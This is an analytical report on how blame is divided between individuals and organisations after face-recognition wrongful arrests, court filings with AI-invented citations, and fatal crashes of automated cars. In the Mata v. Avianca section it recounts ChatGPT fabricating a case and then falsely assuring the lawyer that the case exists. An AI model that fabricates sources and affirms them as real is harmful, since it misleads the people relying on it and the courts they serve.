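Detroit had at most one similar warning before it arrested Williams. On July 31, 2019, the day Bussa submitted the Williams request, police arrested Michael Oliver in another of Bussa's cases, again after a false match and a lineup. Oliver has tattoos covering his arms, and the man in the video had none. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two weeks later. Four earlier cases were not enough to show a pattern for Thompson, so Oliver's alone is unlikely to be enough for Williams, even though it was much more like Williams's case than those four were like Thompson's.

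*Canton* left open the possibility that a city could be liable without a pattern of violations if the need for training was obvious. The Court's example was a city that arms its officers and sends them to catch fleeing suspects without teaching them when they may shoot. In *Connick*, the Court declined to extend this to prosecutors, who learn the relevant law at law school. A new detective who has had no training on warrants since the police academy seems closer to the armed officer than to a prosecutor, so this may have been Williams's best argument on training. He could also argue that the police department had a custom of letting detectives run cases as they liked and having unqualified supervisors approve warrants.

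Woodruff could have cited the arrests of Williams and Oliver as earlier warnings. But the parties had agreed to drop Detroit from her suit in November 2024, so the court never considered what the city should have learned from those arrests.

In cases like Osorio's, a city can cite its written policy to suggest that the officer disobeyed it. Robert Dillon's suit in Florida challenges that defense. Police in Jacksonville Beach, a city Dillon had never visited, obtained a warrant for his arrest after a reported "93% match". According to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*, the city's policy described matches as leads, but the suit alleges that officers had no clear rules for checking them. The ACLU of Maryland notes that in most of the known wrongful arrests, police had received a warning not to rely on the match alone. If officers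 in many departments ignore the same warning, a process that relies on warnings is probably more at fault than each officer.

Dillon is one of 15 people in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested after face recognition, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (June 2026). The true number is probably higher, because some people never learn that software led the police to them. Calculating how often searches go wrong would also require knowing how many searches led to arrests.

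### What Detroit changed

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 without admitting liability. It paid him $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the new rules, which the court can enforce for four years:

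- Police may not seek a warrant based only on a match and a lineup. They need additional independent, reliable evidence.
- A match alone does not justify a lineup. A supervisor must first confirm that other reliable evidence points to the suspect.
- Only eyewitnesses may view a lineup. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect shows the photos one at a time.
- Examiners must disclose flaws in the image they searched with, and how many other photos of the suspect were in the database. They attach this report to any warrant request.
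- Two commanders must approve an arrest or warrant request in writing.
- Officers who request searches must have training in face recognition.
- The department must audit arrests and warrants that followed face recognition leads from February 2017 to August 2023, and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.

The first two rules address a weakness that more reviewers would not have fixed. Craig had said that the September 2019 policy, which required two levels of review, would have prevented Williams's arrest. Woodruff's match passed both levels. The victim then chose her, which seemed to confirm the match, but the software had selected Woodruff because she looked like the woman in the video.

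Suppose police run 100 searches and the lead is the culprit in 20 of them. Witnesses pick the culprit from a lineup in 18 of those 20 cases. If the 80 innocent suspects look no more like the culprit than the others in the lineup do, witnesses might pick eight of them, and 18 of 26 identifications (69 percent) would be correct. But if witnesses pick 48 of the 80 because the software chose lookalikes, only 18 of 66 (27 percent) would be correct, which is little better than the 20 percent accuracy of the search alone.

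No published study seems to have tested whether the new rules reduced wrongful arrests. A lack of new cases would be weak evidence that they did, because Detroit had only three known wrongful arrests in the six and a half years that the audit covers. At that rate, there would be about one chance in three of seeing none in the next two and a half years, even if nothing had changed. The audit is a better starting point because it checks for unsupported arrests and warrants whether or not anybody sued. Repeating it on cases since 2024 would show whether detectives now find independent evidence.

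### Federal suits against police departments

Detroit agreed to these changes, but an individual victim can rarely force a police department to make them. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked could not get a court order restricting chokeholds, because he hadn't shown that the police were likely to choke him again.

Congress gave the Justice Department a way around this problem in 1994. Under a statute now at 34 U.S.C. §12601, the department can sue a police force for a "pattern or practice" of violating people's rights. The same phrase appears in the employment law behind *Teamsters*. The department can seek a court order but not damages. Usually it investigates, publishes its findings and negotiates a consent decree, which is a settlement that a judge enforces, often with an independent monitor.

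Three wrongful arrests in six years would be weak evidence of a pattern. A regular practice of seeking warrants based only on a face recognition match and a lineup would be much stronger evidence, if courts held that such warrants lack probable cause. For example, if an audit found that 60 of 100 warrants had no other support, the department would not need to prove which of the 60 suspects were innocent.

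Research on these interventions is mixed. Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017), in *Police Consent Decrees and the Reduction in Civil Rights Litigation*, studied 23 jurisdictions and found modest reductions in civil rights suits. Officers may have violated fewer rights, but some improvement was likely anyway because consent decrees tend to follow unusually bad periods.

*Policing the Police* (Devi and Fryer, 2020) examined crime instead of misconduct. Homicides and total crime fell on average after most investigations. But in five cities where the investigation followed a widely publicized incident of deadly force, the study estimated almost 900 additional homicides over two years. The leading explanation was that officers sharply reduced their contact with the public. The results depend on estimates of what crime would have been without the investigations, which are especially hard to make for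 cities where a police killing had just caused public outrage.

The federal government has largely stopped using this power. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a review of existing consent decrees. The next month the Justice Department moved to drop its suits against Minneapolis and Louisville, closed investigations of six other police forces, and retracted its findings against those six. The statute remains in force, so a later administration could resume such suits. Some states, including California and Illinois, give their attorneys general a similar power.

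## Lawyers and firms that filed invented citations

Court filings allow a clearer comparison between individual and organizational fault than arrests do. Lawyers in very different offices have made the same mistake of citing a court decision that an AI system invented. Anyone with access to court records can confirm that the decision doesn't exist. The lawyers then usually have to tell a judge who wrote the passage, who reviewed it and what rules their firm had.

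### How a false citation gets into a brief

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Legal citations follow a rigid format of party names, volume and page numbers, a court and a year, so a model can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that does not exist.

The best-known example comes from a passenger's suit against Avianca over an injured knee. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed to show that the airline's bankruptcy had extended the deadline for suing. According to Judge Castel's 2023 opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue that point, then asked it for supporting cases, and then for more. One result was an invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a volume and page number that belong to an unrelated case. ChatGPT's text of the decision began as a wrongful death claim, turned into a complaint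 about an overbooked flight, and cited several other cases that don't exist. When Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist".

A lawyer would ordinarily check each citation by looking it up in a legal database and opening the decision. The lawyer has to confirm that the case exists, contains any words the brief quotes, and supports the point it is cited for. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this from the nonprofit Free Law Project. Citations from specialist research software also need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal tools that retrieve real documents before answering.

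### How common the error is

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such errors. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 by November 23, 2026.

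The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. But the decline may be smaller than it looks. The database now lists 944 cases from before 2026, but it listed only 690 in mid-December 2025. It therefore seems to have gained well over 100 older cases retroactively, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

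Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few where AI use was only alleged. It can't include false citations that nobody noticed, and there is no count of filings prepared with AI to compare it with. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

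Hicks notes that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. These people have no firm to blame, so only the cases involving lawyers can help separate a person's error from an organization's.

### Joint responsibility in *Mata*

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to an American federal court certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, as far as the lawyer can tell after a reasonable inquiry. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that judges could punish only the lawyer who signed the document, not the firm. A 1993 amendment reversed this, and a firm must now share responsibility for a violation by its partner, associate or employee "absent exceptional circumstances". This is close to vicarious liability, because the judge doesn't have to find that the firm itself was careless.

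Schwartz's firm, Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, worked mostly in state courts. It had no account with either of the two main legal databases, and its cheaper service gave Schwartz only limited access to federal cases. Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. LoDuca read it for "flow" and grammar but did not look up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

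The firm took on a federal case without adequate research tools, and the person who signed the brief didn't check the research. A regulator could identify organizational causes from those facts alone, but Castel found bad faith mainly because of what the two lawyers did later. Avianca's lawyers reported on March 15, 2023, that they couldn't find the cases. Castel ordered copies in April, and LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. He also falsely told the court he was on vacation. Neither lawyer admitted the truth until May 25. Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted it soon after the first challenge.

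Castel found no exceptional circumstances that would excuse the firm, so he ordered it and the two lawyers to jointly pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

### A handoff between two firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, two much larger firms made the same mistake. A partner at Ellis George was preparing for a trial due to start on April 14, 2025, the same day a brief in *Lacey* was due. Short of time, the partner used three AI tools to prepare an outline and emailed it to lawyers at K&L Gates, who were working on the same case. An associate there turned it into a brief. He checked the cases he had found himself but assumed that the partner's had already been checked. A K&L Gates partner assumed that Ellis George would check everything before filing, but nobody did. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least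 two of the cases didn't exist.

As a precaution, K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using specialist legal AI tools without training, and neither of its lawyers on the brief had access. This did not guard against AI-generated research that arrived by email from another firm. K&L Gates would have caught the problem if it had required someone to look up every citation, whatever its source.

The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, to handle disputes over evidence in the case. He couldn't verify two of the citations and told the lawyers. They sent back a version without those two errors but with about half a dozen others, along with an email thanking him for catching errors they had "inadvertently included". In his order, Wilner suggested that this was perhaps the worst part of the episode (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025).

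He called it a "collective debacle". He threw out the briefs, refused the client's request for more evidence, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He imposed nothing on the individual lawyers because their admissions and apologies were full and sincere. The client was not at fault but still lost the motion.

If a junior lawyer costs $300 an hour and takes five minutes to check a citation, checking all 27 would have cost $675, about 2 percent of what the firms had to pay. Under the Hand formula, the check was worth making if the chance of such a loss was above 2 percent, even ignoring the harm to the client. With AI-generated citations in the draft, the chance was surely higher.

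The Ellis George partner wrote that "our process broke down at several levels across both firms". That seems right, although he also took personal responsibility. Each lawyer did part of the job and left the checking to someone else, as did the coders in the AI teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied.

### Why Butler Snow went free

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama reached nearly the opposite result. Butler Snow, a large firm, was defending a former head of Alabama's prisons. William Cranford drafted two motions and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, the partner Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, and five turned out to be false. Cranford checked Reeves's additions for typographical errors, signed the motions and filed them. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, didn't read the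 first motion and only skimmed the second, but his name was on both.

Judge Anna Manasco reprimanded all three publicly, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She thought that the small fines other judges had imposed were plainly not working. But she released the firm, finding that it had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct". She relied on several facts:

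- In June 2023 the firm's general counsel had warned every lawyer in writing that AI output could look well researched and be wholly wrong.
- The same email required written permission from a practice group leader to use such tools for research, and a full check of the results by traditional means. Reeves knew about the limits and admitted ignoring them.
- The firm had set up a committee to write a fuller AI policy, and some of its lawyers had published articles about the dangers.
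- After the false citations came to light, it apologized and promised more training and a check of every citation before filing. It also paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to audit its lawyers' earlier work. A team of 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications.

The ruling gives firms less protection than it might seem to. Both motions concerned the exchange of evidence, and Rule 11 doesn't apply to such motions. Manasco therefore had to use the court's inherent power to punish misconduct, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. A firm that had warned its lawyers for two years could easily show that it hadn't acted in bad faith. If Reeves had put the same citations in a motion covered by Rule 11, the firm would normally have shared responsibility unless its policy counted as an exceptional circumstance, which Manasco didn't have to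 decide.

Her findings also contain much evidence that the firm's process was at fault. Cranford testified that he didn't normally check citations his supervisors added. Lunsford explained that in his group whoever added a citation was expected to have verified it, and that the team often reused material from earlier briefs. The firm had no policy on whose names should appear on a filing. The group had worked this way for well over a decade, though Manasco treated Lunsford's failure to require checks as his personal fault. Another junior lawyer in the group would probably have filed the motions just as Cranford did, which under Reason's substitution test suggests the process was at fault.

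The audit is strong evidence that false citations were rare at the firm. If one citation in 800 had been false, a check of 2,400 would have had only about a 5 percent chance of finding none. False citations tend to come in clusters, so the true chance is somewhat higher. But the audit doesn't show that the firm would have caught a false citation if a partner had added one. To learn that, the firm could have planted a few false citations in partners' edits and counted how many the junior lawyers found, though judging by Cranford's testimony, he would have missed them all.

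The two rulings also differ because the judges reasoned differently. Lawyers in both cases apologized and accepted responsibility. Wilner thought that was a reason to spare them, while Manasco thought only a harsher penalty would deter others.

### What supervisors owe

Lawyers' professional rules make the people who run a firm partly responsible for its process. Rule 5.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, the template for most states' rules, requires partners and other managers to make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that give reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers follow the rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows them. Supervisors are also responsible for a violation if they ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing.

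Rule 5.3 sets similar duties for work by people who are not lawyers. In 2012 the association changed "assistants" to "assistance" in the rule's title, which makes the rule easier to apply to outside services and software. Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies both rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, managers should set clear policies on AI use, and supervisors should make sure that lawyers and staff are trained and follow those policies. The amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, and the Model Rules regulate individual lawyers. New York and New Jersey are unusual in also placing the Rule 5.1 duty on firms.

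Under these rules, a manager who has no reasonable system can be at fault even if nobody has filed a false citation, but one with a good system isn't automatically responsible when a colleague evades it. Junior lawyers remain responsible too. Rule 5.2 protects them if they follow a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question, but whether a case exists isn't arguable.

In June 2025, the High Court in London decided *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases. In the other, a solicitor had relied on the client's own research, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also said that guidance alone was not enough, and that heads of chambers (the barristers who lead shared offices) and managing partners had to take "practical and effective measures"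 to ensure that everyone providing legal services understood and complied with their duties when using AI. The court said it would ask in future hearings of this kind whether those leaders had done so.

A firm can't answer that question in an English court just by producing a policy. Butler Snow could show that it had warned everyone, but it would have had a harder time showing that its measures were effective in Lunsford's group.

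A senior prosecutor in the English prosecution service has since cited an invented case to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search. A ban on chatbots might not have prevented this, because search engines now put AI answers above their ordinary results.

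### Corrections that left errors in place

Several later rulings depended on what lawyers did after someone pointed out an error. In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, reported that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a correction. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases.

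That lawyer also headed the firm's AI subcommittee. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally but did not penalize the firm. Brinsa adds that the firm had a written AI policy and had trained over 200 of its staff. The result resembles *Johnson* and raises the same doubt about the policy. If the person in charge of the AI rules didn't follow them even after a warning, the training may have had little effect on anyone else. But few firms could design a process that stops the person they trust to run it. The cases in the brief were also real, so software that only checks whether a case exists would not have flagged them.

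Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases, according to a June 2026 post by Masnick in *ai hallucinations*. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge found fictitious citations in three filings by one California lawyer. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that the judge barred the lawyer from the case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs.

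A second bad filing is usually stronger evidence of fault than the first. The lawyers may not have known that anything was wrong before they were warned, but afterwards they have reason to check the remaining citations, which takes a few hours. If several people at a firm see the warning and nobody checks, the firm probably has no procedure for handling errors. If a lone lawyer refiles without telling colleagues, that is much weaker evidence of a fault in the firm.

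Firms that respond well can avoid sanctions even if they respond late. Gordon Rees, another large firm, at first denied using AI in a bankruptcy case involving Jackson Hospital. It later admitted the misuse, voluntarily paid legal fees and adopted a policy requiring citation checks for every brief. Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* reports that the judge reprimanded the lawyer, who had left the firm, but did not sanction the firm. He required it to give all its attorneys the opinion and its updated policies.

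Giving firms credit for repairs encourages them to make repairs, much as the sentencing guidelines reward companies for reporting themselves. But a new policy doesn't show that the firm was careful before. Giving credit also favors large firms, since a smaller firm like Levidow, Levidow & Oberman could hardly have hired 28 outside lawyers to audit its old briefs.

### Should a written ban protect an overworked office?

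Suppose a firm requires its lawyers to check AI-generated citations before filing them. It also expects each junior lawyer to finish four briefs a week, with 30 citations in each. At five minutes per citation, the checks take ten hours. If other work leaves only four hours, the lawyer can check 48 of the 120 citations. One of the other 72 turns out to be invented.

The firm has a reasonable case for blaming the lawyer. The rule was clear, and the duty not to mislead a court is personal. A lawyer who runs out of time can ask for an extension, cite fewer cases or tell a supervisor that nobody has checked the brief. Heavy workloads are common at law firms, but invented citations are rare. Most of the known examples come from people representing themselves, who have only their own case to prepare. If a ban never reduced a firm's liability, the firm would have less reason to adopt and enforce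 one.

But this firm's lawyers can't satisfy both its rule and its workload. The firm sets the targets and collects the fees from the extra briefs, while the junior lawyer takes the blame for the missing six hours. That makes the ban cosmetic compliance. The professional rules support this view. The official commentary on the Model Rules requires lawyers to control their workload so that they can handle each matter competently. In a 2006 opinion about public defenders, the American Bar Association said supervisors must monitor the workloads of the lawyers under them.

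The second argument seems stronger when the firm knew, or could easily have found out, that its lawyers didn't have time to check. Many firms could find out from their billing records, where lawyers log their time in six-minute units. If a firm filed 50 briefs in a year and the records show no time spent checking citations for 40 of them, its managers had good reason to ask whether anyone was following the ban. If the records show regular checks and one lawyer skipped them, most of the blame belongs to that lawyer.

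Neither Wilner nor Manasco made a finding about workload, though both had some evidence of pressure. The Ellis George partner was about to start a trial. Reeves sent back one of his edits at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning, and Lunsford said other work had kept him from reading the first motion. One late night doesn't prove that a firm overworks its lawyers, and Reeves did not offer it as an excuse. Time records for the whole group would have been better evidence.

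## Safety drivers, car owners and the makers of automated cars

A lawyer usually has hours to check a citation, but the person at the wheel of a partly automated car may have two seconds to react, after many miles in which the car needed no help. Prosecutors, crash investigators and jurors divided the blame between the driver and a company in very different ways after two fatal crashes, in Arizona in 2018 and Florida in 2019.

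### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel of a Volvo SUV that was driving itself around Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing its own driving software in the car, and Vasquez's job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. At 9:58 p.m. the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB found that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.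 Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the driver to respond during that second without alerting her. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

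A camera inside the car showed that Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down toward the center console. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Streaming records showed that her account was playing a television show for the whole trip. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later disputed part of this, saying she had been looking at a messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

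### One defendant and a list of causes

The local prosecutor's office had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk, decided in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Polk (2019) gave no reasons in the letter announcing this decision. She returned the case to the local prosecutors and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

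Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash was only a matter of time because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

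Like the prosecutors, the NTSB identified Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the main cause. But it also listed three failings at Uber that contributed to the crash: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and no adequate means of dealing with their automation complacency. Automation complacency is the tendency to stop monitoring a machine closely enough, usually because it seldom fails. The NTSB traced all three failings to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It added that Herzberg, who had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, had crossed in an unsafe place, and that Arizona had done too little to oversee tests of automated cars.

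The two results differ largely because the NTSB and the prosecutors have different jobs. The NTSB tries to prevent the next accident, so it lists anything that somebody could usefully change. By law it doesn't assign blame, and nobody can use its report as evidence in a suit for damages. Its method is close to Reason's system approach. A prosecutor has to prove every element of a crime against a particular defendant, and contributing to a death is not a crime in itself.

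Arizona law also made Vasquez much easier to prosecute than Uber. The state prohibited watching a screen while driving but had no rule requiring companies to check whether their test drivers were doing so, and Uber didn't have to apply for permission to test. Under Arizona's criminal code, a company is generally guilty of a felony such as negligent homicide only if its directors or a senior manager took part in the conduct, authorized it or recklessly tolerated it. That is much narrower than the federal rule of *respondeat superior*.

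Prosecutors would therefore have needed to show, for example, that a senior manager knew drivers were watching their phones and let them continue. The evidence for this is mixed. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, so it knew about the problem. But it fired nine of them and retrained the other nine, which suggests that it didn't tolerate phone use.

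### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person with little real control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Whether the term fits Vasquez depends on what she could have done and what Uber had arranged.

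Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash. The road was straight for the last 3.9 seconds, streetlights lit it, and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The car's brakes worked, Vasquez's three weeks of training had covered jaywalking pedestrians, and she had made 73 earlier trips around the same route with the software driving. On the first loop that evening, she chose to look down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, which was much worse than a brief lapse of attention.

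Uber, though, had removed most of what might have protected Herzberg from a driver like that:

- Until the fall of 2017, two people rode in each test car. Uber cut this to one so that it could run more cars, after giving drivers a tablet that made it easier to record unusual events.
- The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off while its software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.
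- Supervisors could watch recordings from the camera inside the car, but they rarely did unless somebody had reported a driver. Uber seems never to have looked at any of Vasquez's.

Checking the recordings would have taken little effort. A supervisor who watched almost any three minutes of that last drive would have seen the problem. It is unknown whether earlier recordings would have shown the same thing. Vasquez had a clean record, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, but a clean record is weak evidence of good conduct if nobody was checking.

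A second employee would also have helped, though it is hard to say how much. If two people each look away 34 percent of the time, independently, both are looking away about 12 percent of the time. The second person's laptop also drew their eyes from the road, which would raise that figure. But the driver would probably have looked away less, since few people would stream a television show for 39 minutes next to a colleague.

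Reason's substitution test is hard to apply to Vasquez. Uber caught 18 of its 254 Tempe drivers committing violations, which is some evidence of how other drivers behaved. But it recorded only the checks that found a violation, so nobody can tell whether it took 20 checks or 2,000 to catch those 18.

Research on automation suggests that most people in the safety driver's place would have paid too little attention, even without using their phones. Like the clerks who check AI drafts, people watching an automated system get worse at noticing its failures as the system improves. By the time of the crash, Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

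The term "moral crumple zone" fits the outcome in Tempe, where Vasquez was the only person convicted for a death that Uber's choices had made much more likely. It fits Vasquez herself less well, because she had more control than the term implies. It would have fit her better if she had been looking at Uber's tablet. The company told drivers to record unusual events as soon as they safely could, and a driver who glanced down for three seconds to do that might have missed Herzberg while following instructions.

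Uber's later changes are further evidence that the old arrangement was a choice, and none of them depended on finding more conscientious drivers. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, each car had two employees and a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. Engineers had also changed the radar frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on.

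### Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike Vasquez, an employee testing a prototype, George McGee was a customer driving his own Tesla. He was using Autopilot, which steers the car and keeps its distance from other cars but requires the driver to stay alert. On April 25, 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked off the road. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

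McGee's fault was never in doubt. Tesla's lawyers said that he had "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the first day, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. He settled with the victims separately, and they went to trial against Tesla alone.

They argued that the car was defective because it lacked software to stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads like that one, a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla had misled drivers about what Autopilot could do. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a blog post on the ruling that sent the case to trial, gives the example of a 2016 Tesla video that told viewers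 the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Telling customers this encourages the complacency that the company's warnings are supposed to prevent.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million.

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Florida law allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

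Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal still seems to be pending. Business groups supporting Tesla argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that braking for obstacles outside the lane would cause dangerous false alarms, and that makers will stop offering new safety features if each one exposes them to a claim that they should have offered more.

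The point about false alarms is serious, and Uber had given the same reason for delaying its software's braking. The argument from industry practice is weaker, because common practice isn't a complete defense to negligence and Tesla had already been warned. After a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in Florida in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers, including Tesla, find better ways to detect when a driver had stopped paying attention. It also recommended that they keep systems like Autopilot from operating in conditions they weren't designed for. The recommendations weren't binding, but they covered two of the three features the victims said were missing, and they came almost two years before the Key Largo crash.

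The dispute over punitive damages is partly about which compensatory figure to use, because Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce compares the $200 million punitive award with Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages. On that comparison, the award is almost five times as large, and the cap would be about $128 million. If the right comparison is with the victims' whole loss of $129 million, the cap would be $387 million and the award is well below it.

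Few such cases reach a jury. In September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash in California in which a car using Autopilot hit a parked fire truck, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The terms are confidential, so outsiders don't know how the two sides valued the driver's share of the blame.

### Shares of fault

The Miami jury could divide responsibility because civil courts in most American states use comparative fault. Jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault, and the court uses the percentages to work out how much each must pay. The Arizona prosecutors couldn't seek such a division because a criminal court can convict the driver, the company, both or neither, but can't split guilt between them by percentage. Uber's failings could affect Vasquez's sentence, but the court couldn't penalize Uber without charges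 against it.

The jurors assigned Tesla 33 percent by judging how badly each party behaved and how closely that behavior was connected to the harm. The figure can't measure how much of the crash Tesla caused, because both causes were necessary. The crash would not have happened if McGee had watched the road, and it probably would not have happened if the car had forced him to. Another jury could reasonably have said 15 percent or 50.

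How much a victim can collect from a defendant who is partly at fault depends on the state's rules. In Florida, each defendant in a case like this pays only its own share. If McGee had no money, the victims would lose the other $86 million, even if Tesla could afford to pay it. Under joint and several liability, which some states still use, they could have collected the full $129 million from Tesla.

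Comparative fault would have made much less difference in Tempe, because Vasquez was Uber's employee. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury found an employee 19 percent at fault and the employer 45 percent. Because the employer was vicariously liable, the court added the two percentages together. A jury that divided the blame for Herzberg's death between Vasquez and Uber would have settled an important moral question, but Uber would have owed the same amount. Tesla isn't vicariously liable for its customers, so in Key Largo the division of fault determined how much each side paid.

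Punitive damages raise the yes-or-no question again, because jurors first had to decide whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to punish at all. They decided it was and awarded $200 million, nearly five times Tesla's share of the losses. The jury found McGee twice as responsible as Tesla, but the punitive award was against Tesla alone.

### When jurors blame the AI

Autopilot was not on the verdict form, because software can't be legally at fault. Some jurors may blame it anyway. To study how jurors assign that blame, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented accidents involving generative AI, none of which involved cars. In one, an AI system deleted a business's files, and in another, an AI system's diet plan harmed someone with kidney problems.

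The participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

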